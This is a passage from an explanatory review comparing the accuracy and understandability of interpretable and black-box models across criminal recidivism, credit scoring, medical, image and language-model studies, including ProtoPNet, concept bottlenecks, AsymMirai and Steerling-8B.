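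Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison, predicting six kinds of crime over both six months and two years. They counted only new charges that led to a conviction. The black boxes did not do significantly better than the readable models on any of the twelve problems. Several readable models also beat both COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a published nine-factor score used in Kentucky. This is the best evidence that predicting re-arrest does not require an opaque model, although Rudin co-wrote both this study and the CORELS paper, and independent groups' results have been less clear-cut.

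In *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) built several models from parole records in Georgia. They found trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and interpretability, and no model was consistently the best.

The US National Institute of Justice also used Georgia data in a forecasting competition. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* describes a test set of 7,807 people on parole. Entrants gave each person a probability of reoffending, and the institute judged the forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. A forecast of 0.3 for someone who reoffended has a squared difference of 0.7², or 0.49. The winners did substantially better than simple demographic models. The institute attributes this partly to more advanced methods and partly to extra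 data from Georgia's supervision agency. Its examples of advanced methods include regression as well as random forests and neural networks, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from complexity.

### Rare outcomes

When few people reoffend, the share of correct predictions can hide differences between models. In another of Lin and colleagues' data sets, police rearrested only 11 per cent of defendants for a violent crime. COMPAS and logistic regression were each right 89 per cent of the time, the same as a model that predicts no defendant will be rearrested for a violent crime.

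Lin and colleagues also studied 1,954 people in a southwestern state, 9 per cent of whom returned to prison. Adding ten facts about employment, drug use and other matters to the original five made little difference to the accuracy of logistic regression, but it improved the AUC. The half of the group that this model ranked as riskiest included 80 per cent of those who returned to prison, compared with 74 per cent for the half ranked as riskiest by LSI-R, an existing checklist. Both tools are fairly simple, but a black box could have a similar advantage in ranking that a comparison of accuracy would miss.

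Angelino and colleagues faced the same difficulty with 29,595 police stops in New York, about 5 per cent of which turned up a weapon. They therefore reported how many weapons each model would find and how many unarmed people it would flag. Support vector machines, AdaBoost and logistic regression, which is readable, found the most weapons but also flagged the most unarmed people. The rule list found fewer weapons and flagged relatively few unarmed people. The best model depends on how one weighs a missed weapon against a needless search.

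### Credit

FICO, formerly Fair, Isaac, is the company whose scorecards Hoadley defended against Breiman. In 2018 it ran a competition using data on about 10,000 loan applicants, with 23 inputs such as the number of recent credit inquiries and the share of accounts never overdue. It asked entrants to build a black box to predict default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that adds up inputs within ten subscales, then combines the results into a final score.

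According to Rudin's slides, this model was right for 73.8 per cent of applicants and had an AUC of 0.806. The most accurate black box, a boosted-tree model, was right for 73 per cent, and a small neural network had the highest black-box AUC, at 0.80. Even if the models were tested on all 10,000 applicants, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so it is safer to call the models equal than to call the readable one better. Rudin also describes the result as no difference in performance.

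IBM won first prize with a model made up of only six questions. Its accuracy was 71.8 per cent, two percentage points below that of Rudin's team, but its AUC was only 0.62. A lender that only accepts or rejects applicants might tolerate the shorter model, but one that sets a different interest rate for each level of risk would lose much more by using it.

The inputs may help explain why a readable model did so well. They are summaries of a credit history, such as the average age of an applicant's accounts. One of them, the "external risk estimate", is apparently the output of an earlier scoring model. Much of the work of finding useful patterns in the raw records had therefore already been done before the model was trained.

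Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford reached a different result when they tested tools that explain the predictions of credit models, in a study with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre. Blattner reports in *Trust but Verify* (Gilson, 2022) that the more complex black-box models predicted default more accurately and were also more equal across demographic groups, which surprised her. The article does not give the size of either difference. Current credit scores often use a few dozen variables, it notes, while an AI-driven model might use more than 600. A lender that switched would change both the amount of information and the form of the model, and only the change of form bears on the accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models.

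Her result still usefully qualifies the finding from the FICO competition. The two results are compatible if complex models gain more from large, detailed credit files than from 23 prepared summary variables. Testing this would require training an interpretable model on the same 600 variables.

### Medical predictions

Doctors have used scorecards for decades to estimate risks such as death or complications, and many medical researchers now try machine learning for the same purpose. In 2019 Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues published a systematic review of studies that compared the two approaches on the same patients. They collected 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning from 71 studies. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 inputs.

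The review's main finding depends on how carefully the original researchers made each comparison. Christodoulou and colleagues looked for signs of bias, such as a flawed test on held-out patients or different inputs for the two methods. In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning had the higher AUC, by 0.34 on the log-odds scale, which is equivalent to an increase from 0.75 to about 0.81. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference was zero.

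Efron's warning about careless tuning of the older method therefore seems justified in medicine. But the confidence interval around the estimated difference of zero ran from −0.18 to 0.18 on the logit scale. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, that interval is consistent with an average AUC for machine learning of about 0.71 to 0.78. An improvement of 0.03 would be useful for many diseases.

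The review also counted single decision trees as machine learning. These trees are often readable and often less accurate than logistic regression. They lower the average for machine learning, so the figure of zero does not exactly measure the gap between the best opaque model and the best readable one.

A medical model's AUC depends on which patients a study includes. Rudin warns that adding obvious cases inflates performance, and mentions IVF as an example. Suppose one model has an AUC of 0.70 on difficult cases and another has 0.74. If a researcher doubles the number of negative cases by adding patients whom both models rank below every positive case, the AUCs rise to 0.85 and 0.87. The gap between the models halves, although neither model has changed.

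### The Fragile Families Challenge

Researchers have also tested whether complex models can predict how children's lives will turn out. The Fragile Families study followed several thousand American children from birth, most of them born to unmarried parents. In a competition described by Matthew Salganik and colleagues in 2020, 160 teams received data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables collected by the time the child was nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The organisers released the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for testing.

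The organisers measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model predicts. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a regression with four inputs. Three of the inputs were facts about the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was usually an earlier measurement of the same outcome.

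The challenge was a harder test for simple models than the COMPAS comparisons, because entrants had thousands of inputs and could use any method. Picking the best of 160 entries by their results on the test families also favours the complex models. But with only about 2,100 families to learn from, a flexible method had little chance of finding a reliable pattern among nearly 13,000 variables. The results cannot show whether complex models would predict better than simple ones with data on a million families.

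### School grades and house prices

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured accuracy and also tested whether people understood the readable models any better. They chose two public-policy problems. For the first, they used 1,044 records of Portuguese students, with 33 variables, to predict who would fail the final year, so that a school could offer tutoring. For the second, they used 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, with 20 variables, to predict which homes would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors would know which to inspect.

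They tuned three black boxes and four readable models for each problem. For both problems, the best black box was XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, which classified 89 per cent of cases correctly. The best readable model, logistic regression, classified 88 per cent correctly. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right for 77 per cent of students and 75 per cent of homes. Some of the student inputs covered the final year, which made the task unrealistically easy for every model.

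Schools and assessors can handle only a limited number of cases, so Bell and colleagues also assumed a capacity of one quarter of all cases. Precision is then the share of selected cases that are real positives, and recall is the share of all real positives that are selected. For students, XGBoost and logistic regression had the same precision, 77 per cent. The results for homes differed more between the models.

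| Model | Homes classified correctly | Precision in the top quarter | Recall in the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| Random forest | 89% | 78% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 75% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 86% | 78% | 70% |

Bell and colleagues emphasise that XGBoost's precision was seven percentage points higher than the decision tree's, which would mean 350 more correct selections among 5,000 inspected homes. They conclude that black boxes did better on measures that reflect limited resources.

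There is reason to doubt the size of this gap. About a quarter of the homes were above the price threshold, and the assessors also inspect a quarter, so precision and recall divide the same number of correct selections by nearly the same total. The two measures should therefore be almost equal, as they are for the random forest and logistic regression, but they differ by eight points for XGBoost and the tree. The gap in recall between the best black box and the best readable model is only three points. If assessors could inspect only a tenth of the homes, the gap in precision would be one point.

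### Whether people understood the readable models

For the second part of the study, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property rental and leasing. Each person saw one black-box system and one readable one, in random order. The black box was a random forest, either on its own or with SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The readable system was either a linear regression shown with its formula or a decision tree shown with its diagram. Everyone also saw an overview of which inputs mattered most to the model.

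Participants then predicted how the system would classify a student or a house. For another case, they named the input that mattered most to the model overall. Finally, they rated how well they understood the system and how confusing they found it.

People's performance with the two kinds of system did not differ significantly on either task in either group, with p-values between 0.087 and 0.296. Both groups found the readable systems significantly more confusing, and the property workers also felt they understood them less well. The education group predicted the output best when they had the forest with no explanation.

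People who saw the decision tree had particular trouble naming the most important input. Many chose the one at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, even though the overview indicated otherwise. Of the 76 property workers who saw the tree, 30 chose one input, 24 another and 20 a third. Of the 84 who saw the linear formula, 71 chose the same input. Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information overloaded people. In the education group, those who reported confusion did much worse at predicting the output, except with the unexplained forest.

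This is good evidence that giving someone a tree or a formula does not guarantee understanding, but weaker evidence that a forest is just as understandable. The overview ranked the inputs, so a person could name the most important one without knowing the model's form. Predicting a yes-or-no output for one student also takes much less understanding than tracing how the model reached it. Someone who knows that first-year grades matter most can often guess correctly, but would struggle to find a data-entry error or explain why two similar students got different results.

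Bell and colleagues accept that users can understand what a model does without understanding how it works. They also acknowledge that their participants had nothing at stake. Participants spent about ten minutes on the survey, whereas an assessor who used the same tree every week might learn to read it properly.

### Why the gaps are small in these studies

Most of these predictions start from a short list of inputs people have already chosen and defined. The outcomes are also noisy, which shrinks accuracy gaps between models of any kind. The CORELS experiments give unusually direct evidence of this noise. Like the optimal-tree algorithms, CORELS counts in advance the unavoidable errors on defendants with identical inputs but different outcomes. The search on the Broward data took about a minute with this shortcut, but without it the search ran for more than two hours and exhausted the computer's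 memory before finishing. There must therefore have been many such errors, and a forest given the same inputs could not have avoided them either.

The researchers created part of that noise by grouping ages into bands, which makes more defendants look identical. More detailed records could reduce the noise and might then give complex models an advantage. Blattner's result on credit is consistent with this, but the Fragile Families Challenge suggests that more inputs may not help much when there are few cases.

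Small samples also make it hard to tell a small gap in accuracy from no gap. Each test in the CORELS study used about 690 people, so chance alone moved an accuracy figure by about 1.8 percentage points. A study of this size could find no significant difference even if the real gap were about one point.

The opaque models in these comparisons were mostly random forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and small neural networks. None was a tabular foundation model, the kind that now leads the benchmarks. Testing one on the Broward, FICO and Fragile Families data would show whether interpretable models still match opaque ones in accuracy. A foundation model would probably make little difference on the coarsest Broward inputs, but the FICO data leave more room for improvement.

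These results also do not carry over to tasks where nobody has defined the inputs in advance. A chest X-ray, for example, contains only the brightness of millions of pixels, so a model must first find the features that matter.

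## Interpretable models for images

To a model, a photograph or X-ray is a grid of numbers, none of which means anything alone. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 of them. If the same bird sits ten pixels further to the left, nearly all the numbers change. A GAM could fit a curve for the brightness of each pixel, but the curves would be almost useless for recognising birds. An interpretable image model must find meaningful parts, such as beaks and wings, before it can add up the evidence from them.

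Image labels also tend to contain little noise, so noise narrows the accuracy gap less than it did for bail, credit and medical records. Rudin exempts photographs from her argument about noisy problems, but she has helped build interpretable models for them.

### Prototype networks

A birdwatcher might recognise a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like the heads of other clay-coloured sparrows. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network built on this principle.

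ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary convolutional network, which searches for small patterns all over a picture and combines them into larger ones. Its output is a 7-by-7 grid, with a list of 128 to 512 numbers for each of the 49 cells. The model also stores ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length, which describes a patch of a training photograph. ProtoPNet computes the squared distance d² between each prototype and each cell, and converts it into a similarity:

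similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of about 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. For each prototype, the model keeps the highest similarity among the 49 cells. It then multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.5 to a prototypical head of that species, and its wing a similarity of 4.4 to a prototypical wing. With weights of 1, these two parts would add 10.9 to the woodpecker's total.

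Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that every training picture has a patch close to some prototype of its own species and far from those of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that people can see the prototype as a picture. The third refits the weights and pushes those linking a species to other species' prototypes towards zero. This makes the model less likely to classify a bird as a sparrow because it does not look like a jay.

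Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with six ordinary networks on cropped bird photographs. It was more accurate than two of them, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate than the other four, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. The best single ProtoPNet classified 80.2 per cent of the birds correctly, and the best ordinary network 82.3 per cent. Adding together three ProtoPNets' scores for each species raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, but someone checking a prediction would then have to examine thirty prototypes per species. On uncropped photographs, a combination of three ProtoPNets reached 80.8 per cent, and the best network in the same comparison reached 86.5 per cent.

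### Concept bottlenecks

The parts in a prototype network have pictures but no names. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that uses named concepts instead. Its prediction has the form

ŷ = f(g(x)).

A concept bottleneck model first uses a neural network to turn an image into concept scores, such as one for bone spurs in a knee X-ray. It then predicts a label, such as the severity of arthritis, from these scores alone. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that score and get a new prediction. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. Researchers have since added concept layers to language models too.

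People must label the concepts in the training images, though not in new ones. Koh and colleagues trained the two functions in three ways. An independent bottleneck learns f from the true concepts, and a sequential one learns f from the scores that g produces. A joint bottleneck trains both functions at once to minimise

label error + λ × (sum of the concept errors),

where a small λ lets the label influence the concept scores more. They tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts and 11,788 photographs of birds with 112. For the knees, the error is the root mean square error, a typical distance from the radiologists' grade on a four-level scale.

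| Model | Birds misclassified | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network also trained to predict the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The bottleneck model matched the ordinary network's accuracy for knees, probably because radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade. For birds, the jointly trained bottleneck was 2.4 points less accurate than the ordinary network and 3.7 points less accurate than the best opaque model, which learned the concepts as a side task but did not have to base its predictions on them. Human knowledge therefore helped the opaque model too, and the bottleneck lost accuracy because it had to predict from the concepts alone.

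### Larger image collections

Early prototype networks did badly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Recent designs do much better. They usually take a large pretrained network, leave it unchanged and replace only its ending. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes for the new ending. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts proposed by a language model, and tests them on ImageNet100, which has 100 of the categories. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes each image with at most 16 visual concepts from a set of 1,024. The table compares each design with an ordinary ending on the same network, with gaps calculated before rounding.

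| Source | Network underneath | Images | Concept or prototype ending | Ordinary ending | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janusz and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 77.9% | 80.9% | 3.0 |
| Janusz and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Large | ImageNet | 82.9% | 84.1% | 1.3 |
| Janusz and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 80.1% | 80.7% | 0.6 |
| Pardyl and colleagues | DINOv2 | ImageNet | 83.2% | 83.4% | 0.2 |
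| Tapli and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet100 | 90.1% | 91.3% | 1.2 |
| Tapli and colleagues | Perception Encoder | ImageNet100 | 96.1% | 96.6% | 0.4 |

Other results vary more. Tapli and colleagues' figures use the best of four models for scoring the concepts. With a less suitable one, the ResNet-50 gap was nearly 6 points on ImageNet100 and 12 points on Places365, a collection of scenes. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compared models that used about 30 concepts with an unrestricted network, which was more accurate on every data set. But *AnyBottle* (2026) reports matching or exceeding an opaque model on six data sets with few concepts. *OPAL* (2026) reports that adding a prototype module matched or improved an ordinary network in 39 of 45 tests, by 2.9 points on average. A gain that large suggests that the ordinary networks were not the best opaque models available, since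 an opaque model could use the same module.

Shortening explanations can also reduce accuracy. On bird photographs, Janusz and colleagues' model was right 87.8 per cent of the time when it could use all its prototypes, but only 67.2 per cent when limited to ten per species. Further training with the limit in place raised accuracy to 86.1 per cent.

In nearly all these designs, people can understand only the last steps. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that prototype models often use a pretrained black-box network to extract features. A person can see that ProtoPNet matched a wing to a prototype and how many points this added, but not why the network gave the two patches similar numbers. In DisParQ, the last steps are also partly opaque, because a small transformer, another neural network, combines the concepts before a linear layer picks the category. The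 concepts also have no names, so people must infer their meaning from example patches.

The small gaps in accuracy are therefore good evidence that the final step of an image classifier need not be opaque, but not that accurate recognition is possible without an opaque network underneath. A column labelled "age" means the same thing in any model, but the meaning of a "curved beak" score depends on what the network has learned to detect.

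### Mirai and AsymMirai

Mirai is an opaque model that uses a screening mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. It was trained on the mammograms of 56,786 patients, and researchers have validated it at seven hospitals. One hospital study, *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, used Mirai's one-year risk scores to select patients for enrolment.

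When Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, Mirai consistently predicted low risk, even for women with visible lesions. Mirai evidently relied heavily on differences between the two breasts. The researchers then built a simpler version, *AsymMirai*.

Mirai and AsymMirai both pass the four standard mammogram images, two of each breast, through the same convolutional network. Mirai then feeds the results into a transformer, which can combine them in almost any way. AsymMirai instead subtracts the features of the left breast from those at the matching place in the right one. It finds the window with the largest difference in each of the two views and averages the two differences into a single score. A doctor can see both windows on the mammogram.

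AsymMirai omits Mirai's transformer, its intermediate predictions of clinical risk factors, and its separate forecast for each year. It also cannot detect a warning sign that is equally strong in both breasts.

The study included 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients but compared accuracy on a validation group of 16,314 patients with 41,988 examinations. Not all of these patients had been followed long enough to test the later forecasts.

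| Years ahead | Patients | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 10,523 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 6,807 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Mirai was significantly better than AsymMirai at every horizon in a test that accounts for both models having scored the same patients. Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap, but that comparison ignores the pairing. At five years, AsymMirai's advantage over guessing is about three quarters of Mirai's. The real gap may be somewhat wider, because AsymMirai had trained on other patients from the same data set and Mirai had not. But AsymMirai is only one simple design, and a more accurate interpretable model may exist. Future cancer is a noisy outcome, so this case also shows that noise does not always eliminate the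 accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models.

The choice of patients affected AUC as much as the choice of model did. Mirai's five-year AUC was 0.76 in an earlier validation that included diagnostic mammograms, and 0.71 when Donnelly and colleagues excluded them.

AsymMirai's windows can help doctors spot the model's mistakes. It rated one woman with implants at moderate risk because one image left out an implant, and a doctor could see the mistake from the position of the window. Mirai correctly rated her as low risk. Both models overestimated the risk for two other women, and Mirai's score alone did not show why. Among patients for whom AsymMirai highlighted nearly the same tissue at successive screenings, its three-year AUC was 0.92, but only five of these 549 patients developed cancer.

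AsymMirai's windows cannot reveal faults in the network it shares with Mirai. At three years, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.63 for African American patients and 0.73 for white patients, while Mirai's AUCs were 0.69 and 0.77. Donnelly and colleagues attribute AsymMirai's difference to the network it took from Mirai, whose training data included few African American patients. They found the difference by comparing results across groups, because reading AsymMirai's last step would not have been enough to detect it.

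### Information hidden in concept scores

A concept score can contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose two species both have curved beaks, but a network tends to score "curved beak" at 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. The label predictor can use this difference to tell them apart, although the concept is equally true of both. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

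I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's score for it, Y the label, and I the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. As *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly harm performance.

Tapli and colleagues replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, or with terms from Roman law, and some concept models still classified more than 85 per cent of ImageNet100 images correctly. These models compute the concept scores as W₁z, where z is the opaque network's output and W₁ is a table of weights. They then multiply the scores by a second table, W₂, to get W₂W₁z. The two multiplications are equivalent to one, so the model can work as an ordinary linear classifier whatever its concepts are called. Adding a simple non-linear step between the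 image features and the concept scores prevents this. With that step, accuracy with random strings fell by roughly 25 points.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used a related test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images so that they no longer match. The accuracy of models that round each concept to yes or no fell to about chance. A model that learns its concepts without human labels and uses unrounded scores stayed almost as accurate as before.

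In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes people had recorded for each bird photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5 per cent of the birds, whereas concept models commonly exceed 70 per cent. Koh and colleagues had used majority votes to give every bird of a species the same concept labels, which differ from the attributes recorded for the individual photograph about 18 per cent of the time. A network trained on these labels can therefore predict "red legs" by recognising the species, even when the legs are out of view.

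Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the picture each concept score could depend on. A linear classifier could recover the species from the scores 72 per cent of the time when each score could depend on the whole bird, 43 per cent with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and 16 per cent with patches of 9 by 9. They also blurred the relevant body part in pictures given to a concept embedding model, which stores a list of numbers along with each concept score. The score fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19 per cent of cases, and a person reading the scores would have had little idea why.

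The figure of 37.5 per cent is not a strict ceiling, because a single online worker labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a yes-or-no label omits shades of difference that a camera records. Saralajew and colleagues also accept Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some leakage can be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. A model limited to such a list would have to ignore real evidence. This is a reasonable defence of leaky models as useful tools, but it implies that the named concepts do not account for all of their accuracy.

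The 2.4-point gap that Koh and colleagues found for birds therefore probably understates the accuracy lost by predicting from named attributes alone. Their knee result is more secure because the independent bottleneck learned f from the radiologists' own concept labels, so f could not have learned a hidden code in the scores. The bottleneck's error was still no higher than the ordinary network's.

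*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a remedy, which is to round each score to yes or no so that 0.91 and 0.97 become the same answer. This doesn't solve the problem with the bird labels, because 112 rounded answers can still identify a species. In Saralajew and colleagues' tests, the scores contained less information about the species when the network saw only small patches and when the scores were trained without the species label. Even then, the model often scored the body, wings and tail based on the head. It did this less when trained on labels for the individual photographs.

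### Prototypes that look similar only to the network

Prototype networks assume that image patches they represent with similar numbers also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption on ProtoPNet. They changed the pixels in a few patches of a bird photograph by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. ProtoPNet then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with very high similarity, and still named the right species.

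Such changes have to be designed, but the second experiment simulated a problem that could easily arise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as if they had come from a different source. When the network was shown uncompressed pictures of these species, the similarities dropped sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same to people. The network had learned to use traces of compression, but its explanations still pointed to heads and wings.

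People do not always find the prototypes helpful either. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 users judged prototypes from 30 ImageNet categories and found only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes fully useful for identifying the category.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on deliberately altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate, so in this case readability did mean lower accuracy. Newer designs may have reduced this trade-off. Janusz and colleagues keep the underlying network fixed and learn the prototypes without using the category labels. On a test that alters parts of bird photographs, their model's accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.7 points, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet. But a stable prototype can still be hard to interpret. On a scale where 1 means that a prototype always matches the same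 body part, their prototypes averaged 0.47 and ProtoPNet's averaged 0.46.

Another approach is to let users repair the prototypes. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), 54 participants looked for prototypes that mixed concepts and sorted their patches into separate groups. The method then used these groups to split the prototypes. This can fix a prototype that visibly mixes wings with tails, but it would not help with the JPEG problem, because people cannot sort patches by a difference they cannot see.

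## Language models built to be interpretable

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No known simple model comes close to doing this well, so researchers who want a readable language model start with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and constrain part of it. Designers of image models did much the same and often lost only a point or two of accuracy. But developers keep making language models larger, and a loss that is small in a small model might grow with the model's size.

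The usual measure of accuracy is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2.72 is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of about 1 in 15. A lower loss is better, and the accuracy gap between models is the difference in their losses.

### A layer of labelled concepts

The largest test so far comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and a series of smaller models trained to measure how much the design reduces performance.

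The team first had a language model tag 44 million short passages with about 500 million words and phrases, which they grouped into a library of more than 33,000 concepts. A second, smaller model then labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of training text with these concepts. In a pilot study, people saw the words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted it. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

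An ordinary transformer turns the text into a list of numbers, h, and scores each possible token y by multiplying h with that token's own list of weights, W_y. Steerling-8B has an extra layer just before this step, which splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, adds up the labelled concepts. Each has its own fixed list of numbers, which the layer multiplies by a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept is present. The second part, u, does the same for about 100,000 further concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Because the scoring step only multiplies and adds, every token's score splits in the same way:

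score of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y.

In an invented example, the model gives the token "goal" a score of 6.0. The concept "football" adds 4 points at full strength and is present at 0.9, so it contributes 3.6. "Business planning" is present at 0.1 and contributes 0.3. The unlabelled concepts add 1.5 and the residual adds 0.6. A reader can see that the model predicted "goal" mainly because the "football" concept was strongly present.

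The split is exact only because the residual is defined as whatever remains of h after subtracting the other two parts. The three parts always add up to h, so on these definitions, deleting the layer after training would not change the predictions. The layer affects the model during training, when the algorithm randomly drops the residual, which pushes the network to express the information needed for its predictions through concepts. This design rules out none of the models considered in the inequality about restricted classes, so any loss of accuracy must come from the training.

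Madsen and colleagues also tried leaving out the residual so that nothing could bypass the concepts, but the model lost enough capability that they put the residual back.

Steerling-8B offers two other kinds of explanation. First, users can estimate how much each word of a prompt mattered by comparing it with a blank. The model is trained to fill in hidden tokens, so it has a learned way of representing that blank. Second, the system retrieves training passages similar to an output, though Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused the output.

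### Does the cost grow with scale?

To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models over a thousandfold range of compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Two families were autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. The other two were diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens, as Steerling-8B does. Only one family of each type had the concept layer.

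For each of four compute budgets, the team trained four to six sizes of model and estimated which size would give the lowest loss. They then fitted the curve

loss = a × C^α

to these minima, where C is compute and a and α are constants. If interpretability became more expensive with scale, the loss of the models with a concept layer would fall more slowly. It fell faster.

| Model | α | Fall in loss from ten times more compute | Estimated floor of the loss (90% interval) |
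|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 12.9% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues describe the result as a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty. That name is slightly confusing because the offset is a change in α, and two curves with different exponents do not stay a constant distance apart. Taken literally, the curves imply that models with a concept layer would eventually overtake ordinary ones by a wide margin, which is hard to believe.

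The more likely explanation, which Madsen and colleagues themselves give, is that the concept library is the same size in every model. It accounts for about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models and 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. It therefore handicaps the small interpretable models much more than the large ones, which makes the improvement with size look steeper. The test is still good evidence that no large penalty builds up over this range. But the library's shrinking share could hide a slow rise in the penalty from the constraint itself, and the intervals around the floors are wide, so the curves are weak evidence about much larger models.

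Extending the power law from the small models predicted a loss of 2.25 for Steerling-8B, and a curve that levels off towards a floor predicted 2.61. Its actual loss was 2.72. Both forecasts were too low, though the second was close. This could be because the concept layer increases loss more in larger models, or because of mistakes in training, some of which did occur. Both forecasts are for a model with a concept layer. Guide Labs did not train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on the same text, so nobody has measured the accuracy gap at that size.

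### Steerling-8B and its peers

Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives the average score over seven tests and the scores on two of them, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Model | Average of seven tests | MMLU | GSM8K |
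|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 48.2% | 17.4% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0% | 65.4% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 64.3% | 46.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 63.7% | 67.5% |

The six peers average 57.8 per cent, so Steerling-8B is 6.2 percentage points behind, or about a tenth of their score. It narrowly beats two of them and trails the other four by 8 to 16 points. The most similar peer is LLaDA, also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Steerling-8B matches LLaDA on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions, but trails it by 20 points on MMLU and 26 on GSM8K.

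The gap was wider after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. On a different set of six tests, that version averaged 33.6 per cent, about a quarter lower than the 45.4 per cent average of five comparable models.

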